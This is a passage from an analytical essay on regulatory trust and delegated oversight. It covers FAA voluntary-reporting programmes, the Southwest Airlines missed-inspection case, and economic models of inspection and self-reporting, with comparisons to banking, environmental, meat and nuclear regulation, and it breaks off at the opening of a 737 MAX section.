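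Rules like these can create trust in principle, but people also have to believe that the local inspector will follow them. Mills and Reiss found that the FAA used institutional safeguards to build trust nationally, while local offices had to build it through personal relationships. Trust therefore varied between regions, often depending on how strictly the local office enforced the rules.

### How employees report their mistakes

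The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which the FAA created in 1997, lets airline employees report their own mistakes. Each programme covers one group of employees, such as pilots or mechanics, at one airline and operates under a written agreement between the FAA, the airline and usually a union.

An employee who makes a mistake normally has 24 hours to report it. A committee with one member from each of the three parties then reads the report and may interview the employee. The members have to agree on whether to accept the report and what should happen next, but if they can't, the FAA's member can decide. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

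If the committee accepts a report and it is the only evidence of the mistake, as in about 90 percent of cases, the FAA takes no action against the employee, though the committee may still ask the employee to take more training. If the FAA has other evidence of a violation, the employee gets at most an administrative letter, such as a warning, instead of a legal penalty.

The committee has less power over the airline, and can only recommend a change when a mistake results from company policy. Mills and colleagues learned at one meeting that some committees hold an issue back until something more serious happens, because senior managers are then more likely to listen. This may be good tactics, but it leaves a known hazard in place.

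Airlines and unions also worried about what would happen to the reports outside the committee. "The program lives and dies on confidentiality," one airline's ASAP manager told the researchers. So when the FAA wanted to look for patterns across airlines, it paid the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, to put a server at each participating airline, where the airline stores its reports without names. A joint board of industry and FAA representatives approves each search, and only combined results that don't identify any airline are released. This arrangement is called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS).

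### How airlines report their violations

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) dates from 1990 and is for companies. To use it, an airline that discovers it has broken a rule must stop the violation immediately and tell its FAA inspector within about 24 hours, and before the FAA finds out another way. The violation must be inadvertent and must not suggest that the airline is unfit to operate.

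Within ten working days, the airline sends a written report that explains what happened and proposes a "comprehensive fix". The FAA office and the airline look for the root cause and agree on the fix. The airline then carries it out and audits the result, while the FAA monitors the work. If the FAA is satisfied, it closes the case with a letter instead of a fine of up to $25,000 per flight.

| | ASAP | VDRP |
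|---|---|---|
| Who reports | An employee | The airline |
| Who accepts the report | A committee of the FAA, the airline and the union | The FAA inspector alone until 2008, now also the office manager |
| What the reporter gains | Usually no FAA penalty | A letter instead of a fine |
| Reports in 2009 | About 45,000 | About 1,200 |

The best evidence on how the programmes work in practice comes from 13 interviews that Mills and colleagues carried out in 2009 and 2010, and from two ASAP committee meetings that one of the researchers attended. The sample usefully includes both friendly and hostile relationships between airlines and their local FAA offices. But seven of the interviewees worked for the FAA, four for airlines, one for NASA and one for a trade association, and the trade association interviewee had helped create VDRP. None worked for a union, so the study's account of the unions'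 role comes mostly from people who negotiate with them.

Mills and colleagues also cite the industry's record safety as a sign that the programmes work. The programmes may well have helped, but the study doesn't compare airlines that had them with similar airlines that didn't, and aviation was changing in many other ways.

A large number of reports doesn't show that anyone is learning from them either. According to AIN's *FAA-Industry Safety Program Needs Work, DOT Says* (2009), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA wasn't getting the full benefit of ASAP. One problem, Mills notes, was that local offices' quarterly summaries contained too little detail to reveal trends. The inspector general also found a case at Continental in which a running engine pulled in and killed a mechanic while pilots were helping with maintenance. The pilots reported the accident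 through ASAP, and the committee accepted their report, although accident investigators would have examined the accident anyway.

The FAA still relies on voluntary reporting. It now also requires airlines and some manufacturers to have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards (Pierobon, *Trusting the Process*, 2026). Avion Express, a European company that supplies aircraft and crews to other airlines, told Pierobon that 70 to 75 percent of its safety reports are voluntary, and that employees at some other companies report only what the law requires.

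### What happened at Southwest Airlines

The most serious known abuse of VDRP took place at the FAA office that oversaw Southwest Airlines. Calvin Scovel, then the Transportation Department's inspector general, gives the fullest account in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (2008).

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. Because of that accident, the FAA ordered airlines to check older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. An airline that misses one of these inspections must ground the aircraft at once, and an FAA inspector who learns of the missed inspection must make sure it does.

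Charalambe Boutris, an FAA inspector in the Southwest office, warned as early as 2003 that the airline was handling such safety orders badly. His supervisor blocked a wider review. According to Mills and colleagues, the supervisor later agreed to one with Boutris in charge, but Southwest officials asked for someone friendlier and the review stalled again. Every five years, the FAA was supposed to examine the airline's system for following safety orders, and it had last done so in 1999.

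Like Boutris, the manager of the office complained, reporting in 2005 that the supervisor had let Southwest change its maintenance programme without FAA approval for at least two years. A separate review found that the supervisor had sent the airline five mild letters when he should have started enforcement action. The FAA's regional office treated the matter largely as a personality conflict, and a review team suggested team-building exercises.

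In September 2006 an inspector who had reported to the supervisor left the FAA. Two weeks later he was a manager at Southwest, in charge of both its compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures. Mills and colleagues describe the two men as close friends. The main events followed six months later:

- **14 March 2007:** Southwest discovered that it had missed crack inspections.
- **15 March:** It told the supervisor that the problem might affect 100 aircraft. He didn't order it to ground them, and he encouraged it to use VDRP.
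- **19 March:** Southwest formally disclosed violations on 47 aircraft, a number it later corrected to 46. It stated that it had stopped the violation, but it was still flying some of them, and the supervisor knew.
- **22 March:** At Chicago's Midway airport, an FAA inspector saw a mechanic repairing a crack in one of the aircraft. It had carried passengers the day before.
- **23 March:** Southwest said that it had finished the inspections. Five aircraft had cracks, the longest of them four inches.

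The 46 aircraft had made 61,224 flights while overdue, 1,451 of them after Southwest had discovered the problem. Scovel estimated that the aircraft had carried 6 million passengers on all these flights.

Other accounts give different numbers. Mills and colleagues date the affair to 2010 and write that six aircraft had cracks and some inspections were up to 30 months late, a delay The Washington Times (2008) also reported. Scovel's list of individual aircraft shows five with cracks and no inspection more than about nine months late. The longer delay may come from a separate case, since Southwest had disclosed in January 2007 that one aircraft had missed a different inspection by 27 months.

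The supervisor eventually admitted that he had knowingly let the aircraft fly. He said he felt that grounding them "would have negative consequences for the FAA", so friendship was probably only part of the reason. In 2003 the FAA started a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies asking it for certificates and other services. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) concluded that managers had come to treat airlines, rather than passengers, as the agency's main customer.

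An internal review found in April 2007 that the supervisor had condoned the flights. The FAA transferred him, but took no action against Southwest until November. It treated one of the whistleblowers worse, taking him off his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

In August 2007 Boutris went to Congress and to the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints. The inspectors spoke publicly on 3 April 2008 at the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's hearing, *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). By then the FAA had proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008).

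The Southwest affair affected other airlines too. In March 2008 the FAA told its offices to check every airline's compliance with safety orders. On 7 April, inspectors looked at 17 of American Airlines' MD-80 jets and found that 16 didn't comply with an order about wiring that could chafe and start a fire. American grounded its entire fleet of more than 350 MD-80s and cancelled 3,100 flights in four days, which disrupted the plans of over 250,000 passengers. In August 2010 the FAA proposed a record fine of $24.2 million, which American appealed. The wiring problems were real, but after the Southwest hearing the FAA could hardly give American more time to fix them.

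The inspector general's office made eight recommendations, and the FAA accepted six of them in full. It began requiring an office manager to approve each disclosure, and started writing a rule to bar former inspectors, for two years after they left the agency, from representing an airline they had inspected. It refused to rotate supervising inspectors between offices, partly because moving even the most senior ones every three years would cost $12 million a year. It also didn't create the independent body the inspector general wanted for investigating employees' safety concerns.

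These changes didn't solve the problem for good. In 2020 the inspector general found that weak FAA oversight had again let Southwest fly aircraft in an "unknown airworthiness state" (Creedy, 2020, *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*).

### When trust is warranted

A regulator's trust is warranted if the evidence supports it and new evidence could weaken it. The supervisor's trust in Southwest met neither condition. Southwest had disclosed violations of two other safety orders in the three and a half months before March 2007, but he still accepted its next disclosure.

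However, the number of disclosures alone is a poor guide. An FAA official told Mills that airlines with good internal audits and a trusting relationship with their local FAA office usually disclose more. What happens after a problem is fixed is more informative.

Suppose an airline discloses a violation and fixes it, and the regulator is 90 percent sure that the airline's maintenance system is sound. After a fix, a sound system has a 10 percent chance of repeating the violation, and an unsound one has a 60 percent chance. If the violation doesn't recur, the regulator should become about 95 percent sure. If it does, the regulator's confidence should fall to 60 percent, and after a second failed fix to 20 percent. These probabilities are made up, but they illustrate how the same disclosure can justify either more trust or much less, depending on whether the fix works.

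In 2007 Southwest responded to missed inspections by adding one employee and counseling its staff on the importance of reviewing safety orders. In its follow-up audit, the airline blamed "individual human error" and declared the fix effective. In February and March 2008 it found four more aircraft that had missed the same inspections.

The FAA also trusted Southwest on things it could easily have checked. It didn't get the registration numbers of the affected aircraft until November 2007, eight months after the disclosure. Without them, it couldn't know whether Southwest had inspected the right aircraft. Downer's argument can justify relying on a company's engineers for judgments that require tacit knowledge, such as the stresses on a fan blade, but not for comparing a list of aircraft with a list of inspections.

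### Why a third party helps

Mills and colleagues think union involvement would probably have prevented the Southwest affair. ASAP gives unions a seat on its committee, but VDRP involves only the airline and the FAA. If the airline and the FAA become too friendly, no third party is there to object.

In one of their interviews, an airline's ASAP manager complained that the mechanics' representative never blamed the mechanic: "It's always a training issue, it's always a manpower issue." This suggests how a union might have helped at Southwest. Such a representative would have disputed the claim that individual human error was the cause, and would have been right, because Scovel found that Southwest had no adequate system for making sure inspections happened on time.

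Still, a union wants to protect its members, which sometimes means keeping quiet about what they did. The union representative on Continental's committee, for example, had no obvious reason to keep the fatal accident out of ASAP, since acceptance protected the pilots. ASAP and VDRP also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show what the union's presence achieves.

In the Southwest case, Boutris, a colleague and their office manager had all raised the alarm, so a lack of information was not the main problem. PASS, the union that represents FAA inspectors, later complained to senators about an "excessively close relationship between the FAA and airlines". The problem was that the supervisor could accept and close a disclosure without any of them. A third party is therefore most useful when its agreement is required, or when it can at least take a dispute to someone outside the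 local office.

### What confidentiality costs

Both programmes keep reports from the public. The reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which normally lets people request government records. This secrecy keeps passengers from comparing airlines and, as Mills and colleagues point out, may deny injured people the information they need to prove negligence. Elected representatives rarely get involved until something has gone badly wrong.

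Supporters reply that without confidentiality people would stop reporting, leaving little to publish. Publishing the number of disclosures could also mislead passengers by making the most honest airlines look the most dangerous.

This reply is convincing for employees, who risk their jobs and licences, but confidentiality may matter less to them than its defenders assume. John Goglia, a former member of the National Transportation Safety Board, told Pierobon that colleagues can usually guess who wrote a report anyway, and that employees care more about whether the company responds. Another specialist in Pierobon's article agreed that believing a report will lead to action often matters more than anything else.

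The case for confidentiality is weaker for companies. An airline already has a legal duty to follow safety orders and to know whether it is following them. Continental's experience shows that an airline still needs some reward for looking hard for its own violations, but that reward can be a lighter penalty without permanent secrecy. The FAA could keep a first disclosure confidential and publish the violation if it recurs after the promised fix. Airlines might then disclose somewhat less, or propose better fixes. At Southwest, secrecy mostly protected an airline and a supervisor who both knew the disclosure was false.

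## Inspection, penalties and expertise: what keeps delegated oversight honest

A firm that shares most of its regulator's goals can still gain by cutting corners. Southwest had strong reasons to avoid a crash, but it kept flying aircraft it knew were overdue for crack inspections. To deter such a firm, the regulator has to make cutting corners cost more than it saves.

Suppose that skipping an inspection saves an airline $500,000 and adds $800,000 to the expected harm from accidents. An airline that bears half of that harm gains $100,000 by skipping, and one that bears a tenth of it gains $420,000. The regulator deters the airline if

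p × F > g,

where p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the airline's gain. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed $2 million for the first airline and $8.4 million for the second. An airline that bore more than five-eighths of the harm would have no reason to skip the inspection in the first place. So the closer a firm's goals are to the regulator's, the fewer inspections or the smaller the fines the regulator needs.

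Inspections cost much more than fines to carry out, so the standard theory since the economist Gary Becker's work in 1968 has recommended inspecting rarely and fining heavily. But at a 0.1 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to be $100 million to deter even the first airline. A firm can't pay more than it owns, and a fine deters it only if it believes the regulator would impose it.

### Making it worth confessing

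A firm deciding whether to report its own violations faces a similar calculation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) showed that a firm will report a violation only if the fine for doing so is no higher than the expected fine for hiding it, which is the probability of being caught times the fine if caught (p × F).

Suppose the penalty for the first airline is $3 million, so hiding a violation costs it $150,000 on average. If the regulator charges $150,000 for a reported violation, the airline loses nothing by confessing, and it would still lose money by deliberately skipping the inspection. The regulator saves money because it only needs to inspect airlines that report nothing. Any fine between $100,000 and $150,000 would both deter the violation and encourage disclosure. If the fine were below $100,000, the airline could skip the inspection,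 confess and still profit.

The FAA's disclosure programme does not fine airlines for the violations they report, which makes sense only because it excludes deliberate ones. This exclusion means the FAA has to judge what the airline intended, and the lack of a fine gives airlines less reason to prevent accidental violations. But Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes the harm has already been done when the firm reports it. An airline that reports a missed inspection can often fix the aircraft before anyone gets hurt, which is a good reason to set lower fines than the model recommends.

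Firms might also admit a small violation to draw attention away from a large one. To prevent this, Kaplow and Shavell propose that regulators keep inspecting firms that admit minor violations. Suppose the fine is $2 million for reporting the worst kind of violation and $500,000 for reporting a minor one, and a firm caught lying can lose at most $10 million. To make firms admit the worst violations, the regulator has to inspect 20 percent of the firms that report nothing and about 16 percent of those that report a minor violation. Admitting a minor violation should therefore reduce a firm's chance of inspection only slightly.

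### When fines grow with every flight

At the time of the Southwest case, the FAA could fine an airline up to $25,000 per flight. Because the total fine grows with every flight, airlines have a reason to find violations early, but it can also discourage them from disclosing a violation they discover after many flights.

Imagine an airline that discovers an overdue aircraft and immediately carries out the missed inspection. If it stays silent, the FAA has a 20 percent chance of finding out, and would then charge $25,000 per flight plus $1 million for the concealment. If the airline confesses, it pays half the usual rate, or $12,500 per flight. For n flights, the expected costs are

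- **confessing:** $12,500 × n
- **hiding:** 0.2 × ($25,000 × n + $1,000,000) = $5,000 × n + $200,000.

Confessing costs the airline less than hiding for up to 26 flights. After 1,000 flights, confessing would cost $12.5 million, while hiding would cost $5.2 million on average. The airline therefore reports its brief violations and hides the long ones, which the FAA most needs to know about. At the full rate, Southwest could have paid about $1.5 billion for its more than 61,000 overdue flights.

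A flat fine of $200,000 for any reported violation would solve this problem, since hiding a violation always costs more than that. The FAA could still fine the airline for each flight it makes after discovering the violation, since the airline can then stop those flights.

### When to inspect

The chance of detection is taken as given in these examples, but someone has to keep paying for the inspections that make detection possible. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) ask how a regulator can keep a firm honest over many years, and cite the 737 MAX as an example of the danger of relying on a company's own assurances.

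In their model, a firm is either compliant or not. Shocks occur from time to time, such as the loss of a key engineer. A firm that has been making an effort will probably be compliant after a shock, and a firm that hasn't will not be. Compliance doesn't change between shocks, so an inspection provides evidence about the firm's past effort as well as its present state. The firm always knows whether it is compliant and reports this to the regulator, which can check only by paying for an inspection.

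The best arrangement for the regulator has two phases. While the firm reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing, and the regulator inspects it on a fixed schedule. If the firm reports a violation, it pays a fine at once and a further charge for as long as the violation lasts. The regulator stops inspecting during this phase because the firm has already disclosed the violation. Once the firm reports that it is compliant again, the inspection schedule restarts. If an inspection reveals a hidden violation, the regulator imposes the heaviest penalty it can.

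The initial fine starts at zero just after an inspection and rises until the next one. Early on, a firm has plenty of time to fix a problem secretly, so it will confess only if the fine is low. Closer to the next inspection, hiding is riskier, so the regulator can charge more. It also has to, because otherwise firms would wait to see whether the problem went away. Unlike in the airline's case, the rising fine doesn't discourage disclosure, because an inspection is certain to come and the expected cost of hiding rises with the fine.

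Suppose the effort to comply costs a firm $1 million a year. Shocks arrive every two years on average, and a firm that makes the effort is compliant after nine out of ten of them. The heaviest possible penalty is $50 million, and both sides discount the future at 5 percent a year. The model then implies that the regulator should inspect about every four years. A firm that reports a new violation pays about $1.9 million if it reports one year after an inspection, and about $9.8 million if it reports three years after one. In both cases it also pays $1.5 million a year until it is compliant again.

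If the heaviest penalty were only $30 million, the regulator would have to inspect every 1.9 years. It would also have to inspect more often if the firm's compliance changed quickly. With the original penalty and a shock every six months, the interval would fall to about 19 months, because a firm in violation would be more likely to be compliant again before the inspector arrived.

### Why regulators stop inspecting

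When this arrangement works, the firm always tells the truth and inspections never find anything. The regulator is then paying to learn what it already knows, and it will be tempted to stop inspecting. Economists call this a commitment problem because the regulator would like to promise future inspections but would rather save the money when the time comes.

A fixed schedule helps because the firm notices if the regulator skips an inspection. In the model, the firm then stops making an effort because it concludes that the regulator has stopped watching. This leaves the regulator worse off than if it had done the inspection.

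Random inspections would be much cheaper if the regulator could be relied on to carry them out, because a firm with something to hide would be at risk every day. With the numbers above, one inspection every 21 years on average would be enough. But even with a diligent regulator, a firm would have a 62 percent chance of going ten years without an inspection. A firm that had gone that long couldn't tell whether the regulator had stopped inspecting, so the regulator could stop without anyone noticing.

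Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways around this. The first is to have one body decide when to inspect and another carry out the inspection, so that the body deciding doesn't bear the cost. In Germany, for example, the European Central Bank or the financial supervisor BaFin schedules bank audits, and the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, carries them out. The second is to inspect a fixed share of a large number of firms and publish the results. Firms can then see that inspections are still happening without being able to predict their own. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the paper that Achim wrote under the name Wagner, points out that this is much harder in industries with only a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing.

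Some regulators can't impose fines and can only give or withhold approval. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) finds that such a regulator can't get steady effort from a firm. A highly trusted firm stops trying because it knows that no inspection is coming soon. The regulator gradually loses trust in the firm and eventually starts inspecting at random. A distrusted firm may work hard to win back approval, but only if it expects an inspection that will let it prove itself. Cheaper inspections can make things worse, because if the regulator inspects too often, approval is worth less to the firm and it makes less effort to earn it.

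These results depend on strong assumptions. In the 2024 model, for instance, the firm always knows whether it is compliant, which is rarely true of the firms regulators deal with. The model still helps explain why a regulator might relax its oversight of a firm that seems to be doing well, even if nobody at the agency is corrupt or careless.

### Escalating penalties

Regulators also have to decide how severely to respond to the violations they find. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015) contrasts a legalistic style, which relies on fines, with an accommodative one, which relies on advice and persuasion. Responsive enforcement combines the two. The regulator cooperates as long as the firm does, and punishes it with increasing severity when it doesn't.

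The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed the best-known version of this idea in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, where they pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where the regulator tries persuasion. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, imposes a fine, seeks criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. A firm that starts cooperating again can move back down.

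The steps in the middle make the threat at the top more believable. A regulator that can only write letters or close a business will mostly write letters, because closing a business over an ordinary violation is out of proportion, and firms know this. The milder steps at the bottom address Mills's regulation dilemma, in which strict enforcement teaches firms to hide their violations. Firms can admit honest mistakes without facing a harsh penalty, but they still risk one if they exploit the regulator's patience.

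The pyramid's weakness is that it hardly punishes a first offence. If a firm gains $100,000 by cutting a corner and expects only a warning, only the prospect of a heavier penalty next time might deter it. Relying on later penalties is reasonable for late paperwork or a poorly kept logbook, where the regulator and the firm will deal with each other many times. It is much less reasonable for a decision about an aircraft's design, where the first violation may kill hundreds of people before the regulator can escalate.

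Even industries that police themselves may need the threat of government enforcement. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued that self-regulation requires a government able to enforce the rules, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *The interaction of private and public regulatory governance* notes that other scholars argue instead that private regulation arises because government regulation is missing or has failed. Both can be true, because an industry might set up a programme without government pressure but still need that pressure to make its worst members comply.

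### Why inspectors need expertise

Kaplow and Shavell assume that an inspection always reveals whether the firm broke the rules, and Achim and Knoepfle make a similar assumption. This is realistic for a missed inspection date but not for a complicated engineering analysis. In practice, the chance of detecting a violation is the chance that someone inspects the work multiplied by the chance that they recognise the violation when they see it.

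Suppose a regulator reviews half of a company's safety analyses, but its staff would notice a serious flaw only one time in ten. The chance of detection is 5 percent, so to deter the company, the penalty has to be more than 20 times what the company gains. Reviewing every analysis would raise the chance to 10 percent. Hiring people who notice half of the flaws would raise it to 25 percent without any additional reviews.

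Inspectors who can't tell good work from bad will punish some firms that did nothing wrong, which gives firms less reason to behave well. They also may not know what to ask for, as happened to the FAA with the 737 MAX. The regulator needs enough experts of its own to notice when a firm's answer is implausible and to find some independent evidence to compare it with, though they don't need to know the product as well as the firm does.

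### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking provides the best evidence outside aviation of what happens when experts can't check a firm's answers. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that the banks can absorb losses. Under rules introduced in 2007, banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital, which banks regard as expensive.

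Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined how this worked in Germany. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, and these accounted for about half of the loans. They moved their loans to it in stages, as supervisors approved the models for each portfolio. Two of these banks might therefore lend to the same company at the same time, and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, with the estimate affecting only one bank's capital requirement.

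For the same company in the same year, banks reported a default risk 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimate affected how much capital they had to hold. Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

Honest mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap. Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they reported as low, so they seem to have known the loans were riskier than their models' estimates. The underestimates were also larger where they saved more capital, for example at banks that were short of it. Yet the banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when they moved them to the new system, and the problem was worse for loans they made after the reform. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models less accurate, and they don't accuse the banks of fraud. Their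 explanation fits Bamberger's point that a company can filter out unwelcome information without anyone deciding to lie.

Supervisors had considerable formal power. They approved each model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. Banks also had to check their models every year and correct them if the estimates didn't match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The underestimates were smaller for the very few borrowers that had a credit rating from an outside agency, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

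The banks and their supervisors both wanted to know which borrowers would default, but their goals differed when the banks had to report this knowledge. It was so unlikely that anyone could show a particular estimate was too low that even a heavy penalty would have had little effect.

### Factories that reported their own pollution

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced or waived fines for facilities that promptly report a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. Repeated violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

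Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, studied the effects of self-policing under the Clean Air Act. After a facility disclosed a violation, regulators inspected it less, especially if it already had a good record, and its later compliance improved. But inspectors who visit less often also find fewer violations, which may explain some of the improvement. A 2008 version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, partly avoids this problem by counting accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. These became less common at facilities that had committed to policing themselves. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among those with poor ones.

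Disclosure was therefore a good sign mainly when it came from a facility the EPA already had reason to trust. Since facilities chose whether to take part, the well-run ones might have improved anyway. But whether the programme improved these facilities or merely identified them matters little for deciding where to send inspectors.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that facilities disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. The EPA's rules partly explain this, because they exclude the most harmful violations, but it is also what one would expect if firms disclose violations when they have little to lose by it. A facility that is inspected less because it reported a paperwork error can more easily hide something worse, which is why Kaplow and Shavell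 would keep inspecting it.

The evidence is mixed on whether firms disclose violations because they fear inspectors. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for extra attention. By contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the EPA's Audit Policy with 551 that the agency had caught breaking the law, and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. That comparison seems likely to understate the effect of inspections, because companies that regulators have caught are probably ones they inspect often.

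Some US states went further than the EPA by giving firms legal protection for violations they discovered in their own audits. Guerrero and Innes studied these laws using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it, because firms had less reason to prevent violations. This is what the theory predicts when the fine for a reported violation falls too low.

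The Audit Policy seems to have worked where firms already had fairly good intentions, regulators kept inspecting, and disclosure reduced penalties without exempting firms from the law.

### Slaughterhouses that kept breaking the rules

The chance of detection is high in meat inspection because federal inspectors are in the plant every day. The Food Safety and Inspection Service opened its new inspection system to all hog plants in 2019. It had tested a similar system at five plants since the late 1990s. At those five, plant employees did more of the sorting, and federal inspectors spent more time checking the plant's procedures.

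In 2013 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general criticised the agency for not evaluating the trial properly. Three of the five plants were among the ten hog plants with the most recorded violations between 2008 and 2011. Large plants have more opportunities to break the rules, and inspectors with more time to check procedures may find more violations, so this doesn't prove that the new system was less safe. But after more than a decade, the agency should have been able to say which explanation was right.

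The inspector general found a broader problem with penalties. Over the same period, inspectors recorded 44,128 violations at 616 hog plants, including repeated cases of faecal matter on carcasses, but the agency suspended operations at only 28 plants. A plant operator who expects only another written notice has little reason to slow the line, even if the inspector is certain to see the violation.

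A plant's own interests don't make up for weak penalties. Consumers who get food poisoning can rarely trace it to a particular slaughterhouse, so the plant bears little of the harm, while it earns more from every additional hog it processes. The agency had inspectors who could recognise contamination, but it rarely went beyond the mildest measures in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

### Nuclear plants that inspected each other

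The American nuclear industry had a stronger shared interest in safety than banks or slaughterhouses did. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, utilities realised that another accident anywhere might lead the public to reject nuclear power altogether. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other utilities, to evaluate each plant. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 book about INPO, takes its title from this shared predicament.

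INPO had the expertise that bank supervisors lacked, because its reviewers ran nuclear plants themselves. It kept its reports confidential, but it rated each plant and showed the industry's chief executives how their plants compared. An executive whose plant was rated poorly had to face other executives whose businesses depended on that plant's safety.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little until March 1987, when the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe criticism of its management, and the chairman and president left in early 1988.

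The commission was what Rees called the gorilla in the closet. It let INPO do much of the work of improving how plants were run, but kept its own inspectors and the power to close a plant. Nuclear power therefore had all the conditions at once: a shared reputation, expert inspectors, regular visits and a severe penalty that the regulator was willing to use. It is hard to say how much each contributed, especially because the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. But Toffel and Short reviewed studies of other voluntary programmes, including several run by industry associations, and found that most had achieved very little.

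## The Boeing 737 MAX: delegation without the conditions

Boeing employees checked most of the 737 MAX's design on the FAA's behalf, whereas INPO's inspectors do not work for the companies they inspect.

Several teams investigated how the FAA came to approve an aircraft that crashed twice in its first two years of service. The most technical account is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. The fullest account of Boeing's internal decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), for which the committee's Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records. The Transportation Department's inspector general also published reports in 2020 and 2021.

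The investigators mostly agree about what happened, but they draw different conclusions about delegation. The House staff blamed regulatory capture, while the technical review team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved.

### How the FAA's checkers came to answer to Boeing

Before ODA, the FAA approved each of the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they reported to it directly. Even so, a National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1980, after a DC-10 crash, that the FAA usually gave manufacturers' work only a "cursory review".

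The FAA established Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorizes a company, which then chooses the employees who will act for the FAA and supervises them through its own managers. By late 2011, the inspector general was warning that the FAA had much less say over who did this work. Some FAA offices also weren't dealing effectively with people who did it badly.

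Boeing's procedures also limited whom these employees could talk to. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that an employee with a concern had to try to settle it inside Boeing's unit first. Employees could contact FAA engineers directly only to better understand the FAA's technical requirements, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. These rules restricted the kind of conversation that Downer's defence of delegation depends on, since that is how FAA staff learn which engineers to trust.

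Congress pushed for more delegation. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA set up a committee led jointly by one of its own managers, Ali Bahrami, and a Boeing employee who worked on ODA. Following the committee's recommendations, the FAA set out to expand the programme. In 2018, as Raso pointed out for Brookings, Congress again widened the FAA's power to delegate. That law can't have contributed to the approval of the 737 MAX, because the FAA had already certified the plane in March 2017.

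### What a unit member does

To certify a design, the FAA first decides which rules apply to it. Boeing then writes certification plans for showing, through tests or analysis, that the aircraft meets them. Someone acting for the FAA must examine the results and decide whether the aircraft complies.

If the FAA has delegated that finding, a unit member makes it and signs a form. Otherwise an FAA engineer does. The FAA also supervises the unit, decides what to delegate, and issues the type certificate.

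The FAA meant to handle anything new or critical to safety itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

People often quote a higher figure, 96 percent, to show how much the FAA had given away. It is one of several that are easy to confuse:

| Share delegated | What it measures |
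|---|---|
| About 90% | Design decisions that one manufacturer approved for its own aircraft, as the inspector general reported in 2015 |
| About 94% | Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 |
| 96% | Boeing's share of the certification work on its own aircraft by 2018, according to press reports |
| About 40% | Certification plans for the 737 MAX that the FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept |
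| 32%, rising to 87% | Certification tasks for the 737 MAX that the FAA delegated in 2013 and by November 2016 |

The 96 percent figure describes Boeing's work in general a year after the FAA approved the 737 MAX, so 87 percent is the better number for the 737 MAX itself.

These percentages also count a trivial task the same as a vital one. A regulator could safely delegate 96 percent of the work if the remaining 4 percent included everything dangerous. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents for the software that later caused the crashes, but then delegated it to Boeing.

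### How MCAS became more powerful

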